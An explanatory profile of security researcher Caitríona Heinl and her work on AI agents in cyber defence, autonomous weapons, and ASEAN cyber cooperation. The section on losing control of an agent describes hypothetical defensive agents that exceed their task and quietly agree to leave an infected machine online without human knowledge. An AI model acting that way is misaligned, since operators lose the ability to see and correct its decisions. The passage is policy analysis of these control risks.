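# Caitríona Heinl on AI, cyber and international security in Europe and Asia

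## Who is Caitríona Heinl, and what does she work on?

Caitríona Heinl is an Irish researcher on international security and cyber policy. She founded and directs The Azure Forum for Contemporary Security Strategy, a think tank in Dublin, and has held an adjunct research fellowship at University College Dublin. Between 2012 and about 2018 she worked in Singapore, where she wrote on cybersecurity cooperation among Asian governments and on software that can defend or attack a network with little human direction. Since 2019 she has focused increasingly on Irish and European defence. She is a lawyer by training, and she usually asks what governments and armed forces should do about a technology that other people are building.

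### Law, Dublin and Singapore

Heinl studied commerce and law at University College Dublin and the University of Innsbruck, and took an MPhil in international relations at Cambridge. She qualified as a solicitor in England and Wales and as an attorney in New York. The fullest account of her education and qualifications is *Caitríona Heinl*, a profile on the site of the Azure Forum, which she runs. It gives no dates for her degrees. Other biographies, such as *Caitríona Heinl* from Pitt Cyber at the University of Pittsburgh, share much of its wording, so they add little independent support.

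The earliest research post these biographies mention was at the Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, where she led the group on justice and home affairs, the branch of EU policy that covers policing, criminal law and borders. In 2011 she did legal research for a European Commission study on non-legislative ways to stop violent radical content from spreading online. This included examining how police forces and internet companies already worked together against other illegal material. She was also project and content editor of a 2012 book on European criminal justice after the Lisbon Treaty. She returned to the relation between the state and private companies in Singapore, where one of her first reports, in 2013, dealt with public-private partnerships in cybersecurity.

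In Singapore she joined the Centre of Excellence for National Security at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and research institute within Nanyang Technological University. SIEW's *Caitriona Heinl*, a speaker biography on a Singapore government events site, describes her as a research fellow at the centre specialising in cybersecurity. She wrote surveys for the National Security Coordination Secretariat, an office under the Prime Minister, on how India (2015) and China (2016, with a co-author) organise their cybersecurity.

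The end date of the RSIS post is a little unclear. Policy Forum's *Caitríona Heinl* dates it from 2012 to 2018. By her own account, though, she had moved to the Cyber Risk Management project at the university's business school, and was organising roundtables for it in 2017. The 2012 to 2018 dates probably cover her whole time at the university, which also fits the "nearly six years" she gives for her stay in Asia. The Singapore Cyber Security Agency, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and several global insurers set up the project together. Heinl worked on its policy side, bringing officials, insurers and researchers into closed sessions to work out what rules a cyber insurance market would need.

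Back in Europe, she worked as lead strategist for Asia Pacific at the firm EXEDEC. From 2020 she co-edited *Directions*, a commentary site on cyber policy under the EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's foreign policy research body. In December 2020 she joined the Irish government's Commission on the Defence Forces, which reported in February 2022.

### The Azure Forum

The company behind The Azure Forum dates from 5 September 2019, according to Topograph's *The Azure Forum for Contemporary Security Strategy Company Limited BY Guarantee*, which reproduces data from the Irish company register. *Azure's Amazonian Boss*, a hostile profile in the magazine The Phoenix, puts the founding at around 2020. The two dates are easy to reconcile, since Heinl launched the forum's commentary series only in June 2020.

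The Azure Forum's home page describes it as Ireland's "first and only independent think tank" for recommendations on peace, security and defence. It is a company limited by guarantee. According to the Azure Forum's *Executive Staff and Governance*, it trades for profit and puts all the profit back into its work. Heinl is one of five trustees. The advisory council consists of Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser to the UK, and Vice Admiral Mark Mellett, a former head of the Irish Defence Forces. The forum says it will refuse any money that would limit its research. It promises only to "endeavour" to report its income by broad category as it grows, which would not name individual funders.

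The Phoenix questions the Azure Forum's independence, pointing to its ties with the defence industry. The forum discloses the main tie in its *Defence Policy*, which reports that the Irish Defence and Security Association, a trade body, has commissioned it as secretariat and adviser since 2021. This is relevant to Heinl's writing about defence companies, though it proves nothing about any particular argument.

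People other than Heinl write much of what the Azure Forum publishes. Its commentaries carry a notice that the views are the authors' own, and the forum takes no institutional positions. This matters most on AI, because a March 2021 forum article on governing AI for international security is by Zoe Stanley-Lockman and is not evidence of Heinl's views.

Heinl still headed the Azure Forum in April 2026, the latest firm date for her post. On 14 April, Trinity College Dublin (2026) identified her as the forum's executive director when it announced an agreement between the forum and ADAPT, a research centre for AI-driven content technology, to work together on AI governance, cyberspace and disinformation. There is no sign of a change since then, and the forum kept adding commentaries to its newsletter site until at least the end of July.

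### The terms her work depends on

An *intelligent agent* is software that perceives its environment, makes some decisions and acts towards a goal. For example, a program might monitor a hospital's network traffic, detect that one computer is behaving as if infected, and disconnect it before any technician has looked. Several agents that communicate and share a task form a *multi-agent system*. The term "intelligent agent" long predates the agents that companies now build on language models, and in a 2014 paper it does not refer to them.

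*Active cyber defence* means proactive measures against malicious cyber activity. For a bank, these range from setting up a decoy server full of worthless files and watching who opens them to breaking into an attacker's computers to delete stolen files. Breaking in may be a crime in the country where the computers are, and the computers may belong to a bystander whom the attacker hacked first.

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A common example is the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into their source. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify. Since 2014, states have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of the debate there is about *meaningful human control*,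 the demand that people keep real control over targeting and the use of force. Heinl has been particularly interested in how autonomous weapons overlap with cyber operations, where the weapon may consist only of code.

*Cyber norms*, a term from diplomacy, are non-binding expectations of how states should behave in cyberspace. One of the norms agreed at the United Nations in 2015 is that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that buyers of network equipment can trust that nobody tampered with it before it reached them. No court enforces this norm, but a government that ignores it risks damage to its reputation and perhaps retaliation.

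Two UN bodies negotiated most of these norms. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) included only selected states, while the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) admitted every member state. In June 2019, Heinl took part in an expert meeting in Brussels tied to the GGE chair's consultations with the EU. That December, she went to New York for a session that the OEWG held with people from outside government.

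*Confidence-building measures* are practical steps, such as contact points and exchanges of information, that lower the risk of one state misreading another. In 2014 Heinl spoke at a workshop in Brunei about one such measure, a direct communications link between Southeast Asian defence ministries. If a country's port systems failed overnight and its military suspected a neighbour, an officer could call a known counterpart on a line that both sides trust instead of guessing.

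That link was part of the work of the *Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (ASEAN), the region's main intergovernmental body. ASEAN also runs the *ASEAN Regional Forum*, a wider security forum that includes outside powers such as the United States, China and the EU. In 2016 the EU's diplomatic service and the Malaysian government hosted a Regional Forum workshop in Kuala Lumpur on confidence-building during cyber incidents. Heinl moderated there and ran a table-top exercise, in which officials talk through an imagined attack.

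### What she produces, and how much of it shows

Policy researchers like Heinl write largely for decision-makers, who often commission the work. In 2020 Heinl and Sheelagh Brady reviewed the research literature on cybercrime for the Irish Department of Justice. According to the Azure Forum's *Latest News*, the review was meant to inform the department's policy and covered the disputed definition of cybercrime, current threats, Irish arrangements and practice abroad. In 2016 Heinl wrote three reports for Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on *capacity building*, which means helping states acquire the skills and institutions they need for cybersecurity.

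She also trains officials. In 2019 she taught at a workshop in Indonesia on putting the UN norms into practice at national level, and she helped train diplomats from the G77, a large group of developing countries, at UN headquarters. Her own profile is the only source for most of these engagements.

Heinl also takes part in policy talks, which diplomats classify by who attends. *Track 1* talks are between officials, *track 2* talks are between outside experts, and *track 1.5* talks include both. The EU and South Korea held their first track 1.5 consultations on cyber policy in October 2020. After opening remarks from a senior EU official and a Korean ambassador, Heinl sat on a panel with the head of international cyber policy at the Dutch foreign ministry and several Korean academics. Such talks appeal to governments because officials can try out ideas without committing anyone to them, which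 is also why the talks leave little public record.

So her influence is hard to judge from a list of publications. In 2020 she was one of two consultants who studied, for the Irish Department of Defence, whether the defence organisation could set up its own research, technology and innovation capability. *Designing Defence Industrial Governance in a Small EU Member State* (Heinl, 2026) records that a unit with that name and purpose followed in 2021. The timing is consistent with the study having influenced the decision, but a department that pays for a feasibility study is often already leaning towards the project, and nobody outside it can tell what it would have done on different advice.

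Her contribution to the UN talks is even harder to trace. In April 2019 she supplied the section on confidence-building measures for an expert report, which fed into an EU framing paper for the GGE and the OEWG. Any wording of hers that reached a UN text would not carry her name. Her part in the Commission on the Defence Forces' work is also hard to identify, because its members signed one report together. Her long list of workshops and panels is good evidence that officials wanted her to take part, but weak evidence that they changed their minds.

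### Her writings in order

Heinl's focus shifted gradually from Asia and AI to Ireland. In 2019 she published a policy brief on lethal autonomous weapons for the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict mediation organisation. She also published an article that year on what the Irish Defence Forces could contribute to deterring cyberattacks. Her chapter on autonomous cyber weapons in the *Oxford Handbook of Cyber Security* came out in November 2021, but its ideas are probably older than that date suggests, because her profile, whose newest entries date from December 2020, already lists it as forthcoming.

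She also continued to work on some of her earlier subjects. According to the Azure Forum's *Research & Analysis*, in April 2022 she wrote about whether sanctions against Russia would split the internet into national networks, and the next month she was in Jordan explaining to Arab officials what they might learn from ASEAN. Her most recent writing, from December 2025 to March 2026, is about Ireland's readiness for threats to Europe and how the Irish state should deal with its defence industry. It gives no basis for assuming that she still holds the views on AI agents she expressed in 2014.

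| Year | Work | Published by or in |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | *Enhancing ASEAN-wide Cybersecurity: Time for a Hub of Excellence?* | RSIS |
| 2014 | *Artificial (Intelligent) Agents and Active Cyber Defence* | NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, conference volume |
| 2014 | *Regional Cybersecurity: Moving Toward a Resilient ASEAN Cybersecurity Regime* | *Asia Policy* |
| 2015 | *National Security Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, in two parts | RSIS |
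| 2016 | *Role of the Military in Cyberspace* | *Pointer*, journal of the Singapore Armed Forces |
| 2017 | *New Trends in Chinese Foreign Policy: The Evolving Role of Cyber* | *Asian Security* |
| 2018 | *Cyber dynamics and world order* | *Irish Studies in International Affairs* |
| 2019 | Policy brief on lethal autonomous weapons systems | Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue |
| 2019 | *Enhancing national cyber deterrence and the Irish Defence Forces' contribution* | *Defence Forces Review* |
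| 2020 | *Peace and security in cyberspace: Universalising confidence building measures* | Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue |
| 2021 | *Maturing Autonomous Cyber Weapons Systems* | *Oxford Handbook of Cyber Security* |
| 2022 | Report of the Commission on the Defence Forces, with the other members | Irish government |
| 2025 | Commentary on whether Ireland can still treat itself as an exception | The Azure Forum |
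| 2026 | *Designing Defence Industrial Governance in a Small EU Member State* | The Azure Forum |

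## What has she argued about AI agents in cyber defence and autonomous weapons?

In 2014 Heinl argued that defenders of computer networks would need AI agents because people could not keep up with the attacks. She also warned that governments had not worked out when such agents could lawfully act or how to control them. In 2015 she extended the argument to weapons, and complained that the diplomats discussing autonomous weapons paid little attention to autonomous software. Both texts are surveys for policymakers. Most of their technical claims come from other people, and she mainly contributes her own judgements about what rules could achieve. They record her views before her pieces of 2019 and 2021.

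### Why defenders would need agents

Heinl published *Artificial (Intelligent) Agents and Active Cyber Defence* (2014) in the proceedings of CyCon, the annual conference of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. It opens with the then-common complaint that firewalls and other passive defences fail against attackers who keep changing their methods. Automation with fixed rules has the same weakness, because its designers have to foresee the attack. An agent that can learn and choose between responses might cope with an unforeseen attack. Here she draws largely on the computer scientist Enn Tyugu, who wrote about AI in cyber defence in 2011.

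Heinl's evidence that cyber defence needs AI agents is mostly American. In January 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the military's systems could not reliably alert a commander when someone had compromised them. It described system administrators as overworked and inadequately trained, and saw signs of burnout. Heinl infers that AI could ease the shortage of skilled staff in the long run. The inference is reasonable, but much of this evidence supports automation in general. The board found, for example, that automated patching and regular network audits were missing, and neither requires an agent that makes its own decisions.

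She is less convincing on the distant future. That part of the paper relies heavily on one forecast, a 2010 UK Ministry of Defence study that looks ahead to 2040. She repeats, without testing it, the study's suggestion that quantum computing could multiply processing power by 100 billion.

### One intrusion, seven phases

Heinl shows where an agent would be useful by adapting a model from Irving Lachow's 2013 study of active cyber defence, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The model divides an intrusion into seven phases. The intruder researches a target, prepares malicious software, delivers it, gets it to run and installs it. The software then connects to a server that the intruder controls, and then steals, alters or destroys data.

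If the target is a freight company, it can do little about the attacker's research and preparation, which happen elsewhere. Once the malicious software arrives, the company can take the initiative, but many organisations notice nothing until the software starts communicating with the outside. Heinl cites a security company's observation that a compromise can take minutes but months to discover. An AI agent on the freight company's network might shorten that delay by spotting unusual behaviour soon after delivery. It could also gather evidence for the staff deciding how to respond, or mislead the intruder with decoys. Lachow's framework covers active defence in general, and Heinl uses it to identify where AI would help.

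Legal problems begin when the agent follows the connection to a server in another country. According to Lachow, cutting the connection from the company's own side and using decoys do not seem to be illegal. The legality of looking inside the server is more doubtful, because it may breach privacy law or the law of the server's country. Deleting the stolen files there means altering someone else's computer without permission, and lawyers generally regard such "hacking back" as illegal.

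Heinl concludes that anyone who wants to use AI tools in this way should first obtain legal certainty, even where the law is arguably unclear. The freight company can follow that advice by keeping the agent inside its own network until a lawyer approves wider use, but the advice is less useful to a government that has to decide what the law should be.

In the same volume, Yale law professor Oona Hathaway discussed another problem, which states face but companies do not. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. It allows force in self-defence only after an "armed attack", and nearly all cyberattacks by states fall short of that. Some lawyers wanted states to respond to these lesser attacks with *countermeasures*, acts that would normally break international law but that an injured state may take to make the wrongdoer stop. Hathaway (2014) answers that the International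 Law Commission's draft articles on state responsibility, which these lawyers rely on, exclude countermeasures that involve force. If the first attack was a use of force, hacking back by similar means is presumably also an illegal use of force.

She also fears that if states answered millions of small attacks with millions of small retaliations, some would hit the wrong party and conflicts would escalate. She thinks the gap in the Charter is useful because it makes states absorb minor attacks.

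Hathaway's argument is strongest against a response that does damage comparable to the original attack. It still allows a state to block traffic or impose sanctions, and she thinks some tracing and information gathering outside one's own network may also be permissible. Hathaway is a little more permissive about this than Heinl, though Heinl is thinking largely of national laws that bind companies. An agent that only traces an attack could therefore be acceptable under international law and still expose its owner to prosecution.

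### Losing control of an agent

The warnings about control in Heinl's 2014 paper come mostly from Tyugu's work on the command of cyber weapons. An agent may misread a situation or a command, lose contact with its operators, or cause unintended harm. Tyugu expected agents to work mainly in groups, because they are most efficient that way. A commander would set a general goal, and the agents would negotiate how to reach it. The operators would see only part of that negotiation, and nobody could verify the group's behaviour for every situation.

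Tyugu calls one possible result an "unwanted coalition", which can form without anything like a plot. For example, one agent might be tasked with keeping a port's booking system running and another with isolating infected machines. They might settle on leaving an infected machine online as long as it handles bookings, which satisfies the first goal and, by some narrow measure, the second. No person would have made that decision, and the port's staff might not know about it.

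The point about responsibility comes from Alessandro Guarino, who wrote about autonomous agents in cyber offence in 2013. He thought existing international law covers an agent as it covers any other tool, but he was unsure whether a state would always be responsible if its agent exceeded its task and chose a target its makers had not foreseen.

Heinl applies these worries about offence to defence with little adjustment. Tyugu was writing about cyber weapons, and an agent that stays inside its owner's network is less dangerous. It can disconnect the wrong machine, but the harm falls on the owner, who can usually see what happened. The control problems become serious for other people once the agent acts on computers elsewhere, where the law also becomes unclear. Heinl could have combined these two findings into a simple rule about how far an agent may go without human approval, but she does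 not.

Later legal work has narrowed Guarino's doubt. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a study for the Australian Army, Haataja (2024) finds that the core legal issues are "not novel". A program is a tool, and the legal assessment depends mainly on its effects in another country. A state that designs and activates an agent is responsible if the agent's effects amount to a use of force or violate another state's sovereignty, even if nobody intended them. Intention does matter for the ban on coercing another state in its own affairs. States still disagree about how much damage it takes to violate sovereignty, whether an agent or a person carries out the operation. France's position suggests that any unauthorised entry into its systems is enough, while New Zealand does not go that far.

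Heinl's caution is still warranted, because Haataja considers automatic hacking back especially risky. The planners of an offensive operation usually know the target and expected effects in advance, so they can check the law first, but a defensive system has to assess an attack it has never seen. Haataja imagines a system called Chaos that protects state A and responds on its own to an attack from state B. If Chaos only traces the source, few states would object. If it disrupts computers in state B, it probably violates that state's sovereignty. To justify using force as self-defence, Chaos would have to establish that state B was responsible, that the attack was grave enough to count as an armed attack, and that a forceful response was necessary and proportionate. Some of those judgements are political, and Haataja doubts that anyone could program them.

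### Safeguards, bans and modest recommendations

Heinl's paper takes its four main safeguards from Tyugu, who says designers of intelligent cyber weapons should guarantee appropriate control under all circumstances, set strict limits on the weapons' behaviour, test them carefully, and let them run only on known platforms. Heinl adds other people's suggestions, such as agents that destroy themselves if they lose contact.

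These safeguards are not equally practical. An engineer can limit an agent to known platforms, but guaranteed control under all circumstances is the goal itself, and the proposal does not explain how to reach it. Testing is limited by Tyugu's own point that nobody can check a group of agents for every situation. Self-destruction could defeat an agent's purpose. Haataja describes a 2019 design by a NATO research group for an agent that protects a military drone from hostile software while communications are down. If that agent deleted itself on losing contact, the drone would lose its protection just when it needed it.

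Guarino had also proposed compulsory signatures or watermarks in an agent's code, so that investigators could tell whose it was. Heinl's firmest judgements in the paper are her doubts about this proposal and about banning the technology. She thinks signatures or watermarks would be useful but hard to enforce, because the states and criminals who worry people most would not comply. She also thinks that a ban could be close to impossible to enforce, that a treaty would bring its own difficulties, and that any tool that can be developed very probably will be.

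In the same volume, Cobb and Lee (2014), two researchers from the security company ESET, object to this way of thinking, though they do not address Heinl by name. In *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason*, they argue that states choose whether to use malicious code, and that treating its use as inevitable is dangerous. In 1994, the researcher Vesselin Bontchev listed twelve objections to "good" computer viruses. Cobb and Lee apply them to a program that finds the source of an attack and tries to disable it, and they see problems under all twelve. For example, the makers might lose control of the program, or it might damage systems along the way. Antivirus products would probably detect and block it. The enemy would also receive a working copy that it could reuse, and they point out that criminals copied methods from Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

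Heinl and these critics partly address different questions, so both can be right. She predicts that people will develop such tools, and they discuss whether governments should use them. But her case against a ban depends on treating these as one question, although a government can own a capability and still accept limits on its use. Cobb and Lee object mainly to code that operates on other people's machines, so their objections mostly don't apply to her case for agents inside a defender's own network.

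Heinl's recommendations are mild given her warnings. She wants independent guidelines for policymakers, studies of both likely and far-fetched scenarios, and a better technical understanding among officials. She also wants governments to inform the public early, before science fiction shapes its opinion. None of these measures would restrain anyone, but she was right that there was little time. According to her paper, tools that could fully automate the discovery and use of software flaws were not yet widely available. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest for systems that had to defend themselves without human help. Haataja recounts that the winner, Mayhem, repaired flaws in its own software, found flaws in its rivals' software and selected which to act on.

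### From networks to weapons

In February 2015, Heinl turned to robots and weapons in *National Security Implications of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. States had held their first talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the CCW the previous May, but she found that policymakers still lacked a clear idea of the technology. She loosely defines increasingly autonomous technologies as those becoming more independent of human control, to varying degrees. She also presents other people's definitions without choosing between them.

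The choice of definition matters more than Heinl suggests, because the same weapon could count as fully autonomous under one definition and semi-autonomous under another. On one of the scales she reproduces, by the Israeli researcher Liran Antebi, a system with "full autonomy" receives its targets from people and then plans and carries out the task alone. The US Department of Defense defines a weapon that engages only targets selected by a person as semi-autonomous.

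Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, thinks it is a mistake to apply such labels to whole machines. A system may act alone against incoming missiles but not against people, or in clear weather but not in a storm. On this view, one should ask which functions are autonomous and what the people who designed and configured the system had already decided. This approach is more useful than Antebi's scale for people writing rules.

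Heinl's most distinctive contribution is her focus on Asia. Countries in the region had territorial disputes and growing defence budgets, and some might see autonomous systems as a cheaper way to gain influence than conventional arms. There were not yet any arrangements for preventing misunderstandings about such systems. She names Singapore, South Korea, Japan and China as the region's technological leaders, and notes that ageing societies such as Japan could turn to machines because they are short of recruits. She admits that the effect on the balance of power was unclear. Her argument about incentives is plausible, but she gives no case in which an autonomous system had made a crisis worse.

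She also suggests that teams of people and machines may do better than either alone, as they have in chess. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov tried pairing players with machines, and the mixed teams beat both grandmasters and computers, even without the best players or machines. But chess players have time to think. Anderson observes that human supervision in missile defence is partly for show, because the weapon must act faster than a person can. Network defence often has to act that fast too. Heinl makes a related point when she writes that a policy may guarantee human control that the technology does not allow.

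The second part of the report covers regulation and industry. Much of the technology is *dual-use*, meaning the same components serve civilian and military purposes, and Heinl found that both governments and companies were driving its development. She was unsure how that would change. She singled out Google, which had recently bought the robotics company Boston Dynamics and the AI company DeepMind. She wanted governments to work more closely with companies and universities, partly to avoid surprises and partly because they would be competing for the same engineers.

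Her view on a ban had not changed since 2014, but she now offered an alternative. She argued that a blanket ban or moratorium would be very hard to enforce, and that waiting until the technology matured might leave it too late for any effective limits. She proposed that governments instead review developments at short, regular intervals, an idea she borrowed from the UK's 2010 defence review, which had called for more frequent reassessments. This is a sensible way to keep rules up to date, but she does not say who would conduct the reviews or what findings would oblige anyone to act.

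Heinl was right to expect no early diplomatic agreement. According to Haataja, a formal group of experts has met under the CCW every year since 2017, and states have agreed there that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. In 2024, the meaning of "autonomy" was still a central dispute.

### Why the weapons debate left out cyber systems

Heinl complained in 2015 that the debate on autonomous weapons hardly mentioned cyber systems. For example, she wrote that it was "not very clear" whether the 2012 US directive on autonomy in weapons covered cyber operations. She was wrong on this detail, because the scope clause of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) states that it "does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) had reported the exclusion more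 than two years before her report.

Her mistake understates her case, because the Pentagon had considered autonomous cyber systems and deliberately left them out of the directive. Haataja cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that including them would have made the policy much more complicated to draft. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that cyberspace capabilities were still exempt.

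The same division existed at the United Nations. Haataja finds that the CCW talks dealt with autonomy in weapons, while the GGE and the OEWG dealt with cyber operations and largely ignored autonomy. Among the exceptions was an OEWG consultation in late 2019, where participants raised the concern that increasingly autonomous cyber operations would be less predictable and would therefore create mistrust. Heinl had written something similar about Asia. On the whole, though, her complaint remained valid for years after she made it.

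She treated the neglect as a gap in knowledge that more research and discussion could fill. Anderson, an American law professor who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, offers a less hopeful explanation. Many states can build cyber weapons and so have an interest in keeping them, but only a few could build advanced autonomous weapons, so the others lose little by restricting them and may gain time to catch up. Cyber weapons already exist, and governments that know them in detail also know how hard a treaty would be to enforce. Autonomous weapons were still mostly an idea, which made it easier to agree on principles for them. He also suggests that some governments simply followed Human Rights Watch, which chose to campaign against killer robots.

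Anderson calls these hypotheses, and one of his premises is doubtful. He treats fully autonomous weapons as a future development, although the Harpy already searched for radars and attacked them without further orders. His point about interests does not depend on that premise. If that point is right, better-informed officials would not necessarily bring cyber agents into the weapons talks, because some governments deliberately keep those agents off the agenda.

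## What has she proposed for cyber cooperation in Asia, at the UN and between Europe and Asia?

Heinl proposed that Southeast Asian governments build shared cybersecurity institutions and that their armed forces set up ways to communicate in a crisis. When UN talks on cyber norms stalled in 2017, she proposed that regional bodies put the existing norms into practice, and she thought the EU could help by providing training and sharing its experience. ASEAN has since set up several bodies like those she described in 2013, mostly in Singapore. Progress has been slower on proposals that involve the armed forces or require governments to take a public legal position.

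### What ASEAN lacked in 2013

In *Regional Cyber Security* (2013), an RSIS working paper, Heinl called ASEAN's response to cross-border cyber threats piecemeal. ASEAN had no common framework, its public documents were vague, and its 2013 calendar of official meetings did not include cybersecurity. Its council for network security had met only twice, and she thought it was moving too slowly. All ten members had a computer emergency response team (CERT), a group of technicians who handle serious incidents for a country. Ministers had set a 2005 deadline for these teams, but Laos did not establish its own until February 2012.

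Members were also planning to connect their power grids, gas pipelines and railways, so weak defences in one country could put its neighbours at risk. Heinl thought the region should act despite its uneven development. She saw an advantage for latecomers, who could build security in from the start. Myanmar, which had about 26 mobile phones per 1,000 people, awarded two telecommunications licences in June 2013, and she suggested that governments in that position write minimum security standards into the contracts. This is good advice for governments that know which standards to require, but many lacked that expertise, and she proposed that richer ASEAN members, the EU or UN-backed bodies supply it.

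Her nine recommendations vary a good deal in ambition:

| Proposal | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Permanent coordination | A rotating coordinator and a contact point in each country, later perhaps a committee with a representative from each member |
| A regional CERT | A team that links the national CERTs and helps them exchange information during an incident |
| A safer ASEAN Secretariat | A check on how heavily attackers target its systems, and training for its staff |
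| A hub of excellence | Scholarships, school lessons, research and a professional certificate valid across the region |
| A secure supply chain | A "cyber-secured zone" for products made in the region, and checks on imported hardware and software |
| Public awareness and civil liberties | A regional cybersecurity month, and assurances that security powers will not creep into other uses |
| Defence and police cooperation | A defence white paper on offensive cyber capabilities, cyber units in the armed forces, and closer work with Interpol and Europol |
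| A common position on state behaviour | An agreement not to use advanced cyber capabilities for destructive attacks in the region |
| International cooperation | Joint working groups with the EU and other partners |

The proposed agreement on destructive attacks would limit states' use of cyber capabilities but not their development. She did not make this distinction in her 2014 case against a ban.

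She knew that such plans would be difficult in ASEAN because it decides by consensus, its members avoid interfering in each other's affairs, and its secretariat is small. She therefore expected quicker results from measures that served trade and social development than from politically sensitive ones, and repeated this in *Regional Cybersecurity* (2014), the version she published in the journal *Asia Policy*. Her guess was sound, as ASEAN officials finished negotiating a digital economy agreement with cybersecurity among its priorities in May 2026 and planned to have it signed that November.

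Coordination took longer. In 2019, a working-level committee was given a year to study areas such as CERT cooperation and mutual assistance, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *ASEAN Member States Agree to Move Forward on a Formal Cybersecurity Coordination*. A coordinating committee followed in 2020. ASEAN's draft strategy for 2021 to 2025 describes the committee's members as representatives of the ASEAN bodies that deal with cybersecurity, and leaves each body's "exclusive work domains" intact. Heinl had wanted a mechanism that could also provide training and organise exercises. The committee is closer to a forum for bodies that keep their own powers. The strategy that ASEAN (2026) produced in July still devotes one part to "synergising cooperation".

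### From a hub of excellence to a centre in Singapore

The hub of excellence is the easiest of the nine proposals to follow over time. Heinl set it out for a wider audience in *Enhancing ASEAN-wide Cybersecurity* (2013), an RSIS commentary largely about attracting young people to the cybersecurity profession. She recommended scholarships, cybersecurity lessons at the earliest possible age, and CoderDojo, a network of free coding clubs that began in Ireland. Japan then had eight of these clubs and Southeast Asia had one, in Bandung, Indonesia.

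She also pointed out that ASEAN's agreements to help people in eight professional groups work in other member states did not cover IT specialists. A certificate that every member recognised would let a Malaysian bank judge the qualifications of a security engineer from Manila. She also expected the hub to attract foreign investment and help relieve poverty, but these claims are weaker because she did not estimate either effect.

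In 2016, Heinl wrote reports for Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on capacity building, including one on models that ASEAN members might adopt. Singapore began a training programme for ASEAN officials the same year. The reports gave her a way to reach the people designing it, but there is no public evidence of what they used from her work.

When Heinl wrote *An ASEAN way of cybersecurity* in January 2019, Singapore was about to expand the programme into an ASEAN-Singapore Cybersecurity Centre of Excellence. The centre would train officials and do research on strategy and law, train national CERTs, and help them exchange openly available information. Heinl hoped it would also tackle familiar weaknesses in ASEAN, such as poor coordination between training projects and little follow-up after expert meetings. In the long run, she imagined countries with opposing views, including China and the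 United States, using the centre to at least work out what each meant by "cybersecurity".

She also saw limits, since some members did not treat cybersecurity as a priority and many governments had trouble coordinating their own ministries. The centre's research would need room for "disruptive and independent thinking" for people abroad to take it seriously. That is hard to provide in a centre that a government funds and uses in its diplomacy.

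Singapore launched the centre in October 2019 with S$30 million for five years. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *ASEAN Ministerial Conference on Cybersecurity 2019* records that the centre was open to companies, universities and ASEAN's *dialogue partners*, the outside powers with formal ties to ASEAN. It now teaches officials about international law, strategy, legislation and the UN norms. Since October 2024 it has also housed another of Heinl's 2013 proposals, the ASEAN Regional CERT, which shares information and runs exercises.

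But the centre does little of what she emphasised in her commentary. In *Southeast Asia's Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025), the RSIS researcher Bich Tran finds that the Singapore centre and a similar Japanese-supported one in Thailand concentrate on government officials. The region has no comparable programme for the general public, and national efforts are sporadic. Tran recommends making digital literacy part of compulsory schooling. Heinl had asked for cybersecurity in the curriculum twelve years earlier.

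Most accounts of the centre come from the Singapore government or from RSIS, Heinl's former employer. They are reliable on what the centre offers but don't measure whether its courses have made any country's networks safer.

### Armed forces that need to talk

Heinl's 2013 paper lists incidents that show how cyberattacks can become part of territorial disputes. In May 2013, after the Philippine coast guard fired on a Taiwanese fishing boat, Taiwanese and Filipino hackers attacked government websites on both sides. A group calling itself Anon Taiwan claimed responsibility for some of the attacks. A government in the middle of such a dispute may not be sure whether a state is behind the attacks. Heinl later worried that autonomous technology would add to these tensions.

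Officers need to know who is in charge in another country before they can call a counterpart there. In *Civil-Military Relations and International Military Cooperation in Cyber Security*, a paper for the NATO centre's conference in Tallinn, Boeke, Heinl and Veenendaal (2015) found that this was often unclear. In most countries the armed forces protected their own networks and helped civilians only as a last resort. European governments broadly agreed that soldiers helping in a crisis should be under civilian authority, but in many Asian countries a stronger military role seemed uncontroversial. Japan's strategy appeared to give its Self-Defence Forces a leading part in responding to attacks on critical infrastructure, although the wording was ambiguous.

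Many governments had not settled the details. France's strategy did not explain what the armed forces would do if a major attack hit essential services. The Dutch seemed to plan to bring everyone together when a crisis came and let them settle questions of command as it developed. Estonia was clearer, at least on paper, and wanted civilian and military resources to work as one under civilian direction.

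Australia had put its civilian and military response teams in one centre and appointed a major general to lead it. This helps the teams share information, but Boeke and colleagues warned that neighbouring countries might read a military commander as an unwelcome signal. Intelligence agencies create another difficulty, because a CERT that learns of a software flaw wants it fixed, whereas an intelligence service may want to keep it open for its own use. They recommend that governments write down who shares what and who decides when these interests clash, and then rehearse the procedure.

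Heinl's 2015 RSIS policy report, *Enabling Better Multinational and International Military Cooperation for Cyber-Related Matters Across Asia*, proposed official contact points between armed forces, joint exercises, agreed procedures for communicating in a crisis, and regular exchanges on doctrine. She thought soldiers might find this cooperation easier than diplomats do, because armed forces have similar ranks and vocabulary and tend to concentrate on putting plans into practice. The ASEAN Regional Forum, which foreign ministries lead, had spent over two years negotiating confidence-building measures and still had not agreed on a list of contacts. It also had little coordination with ASEAN's defence ministers.

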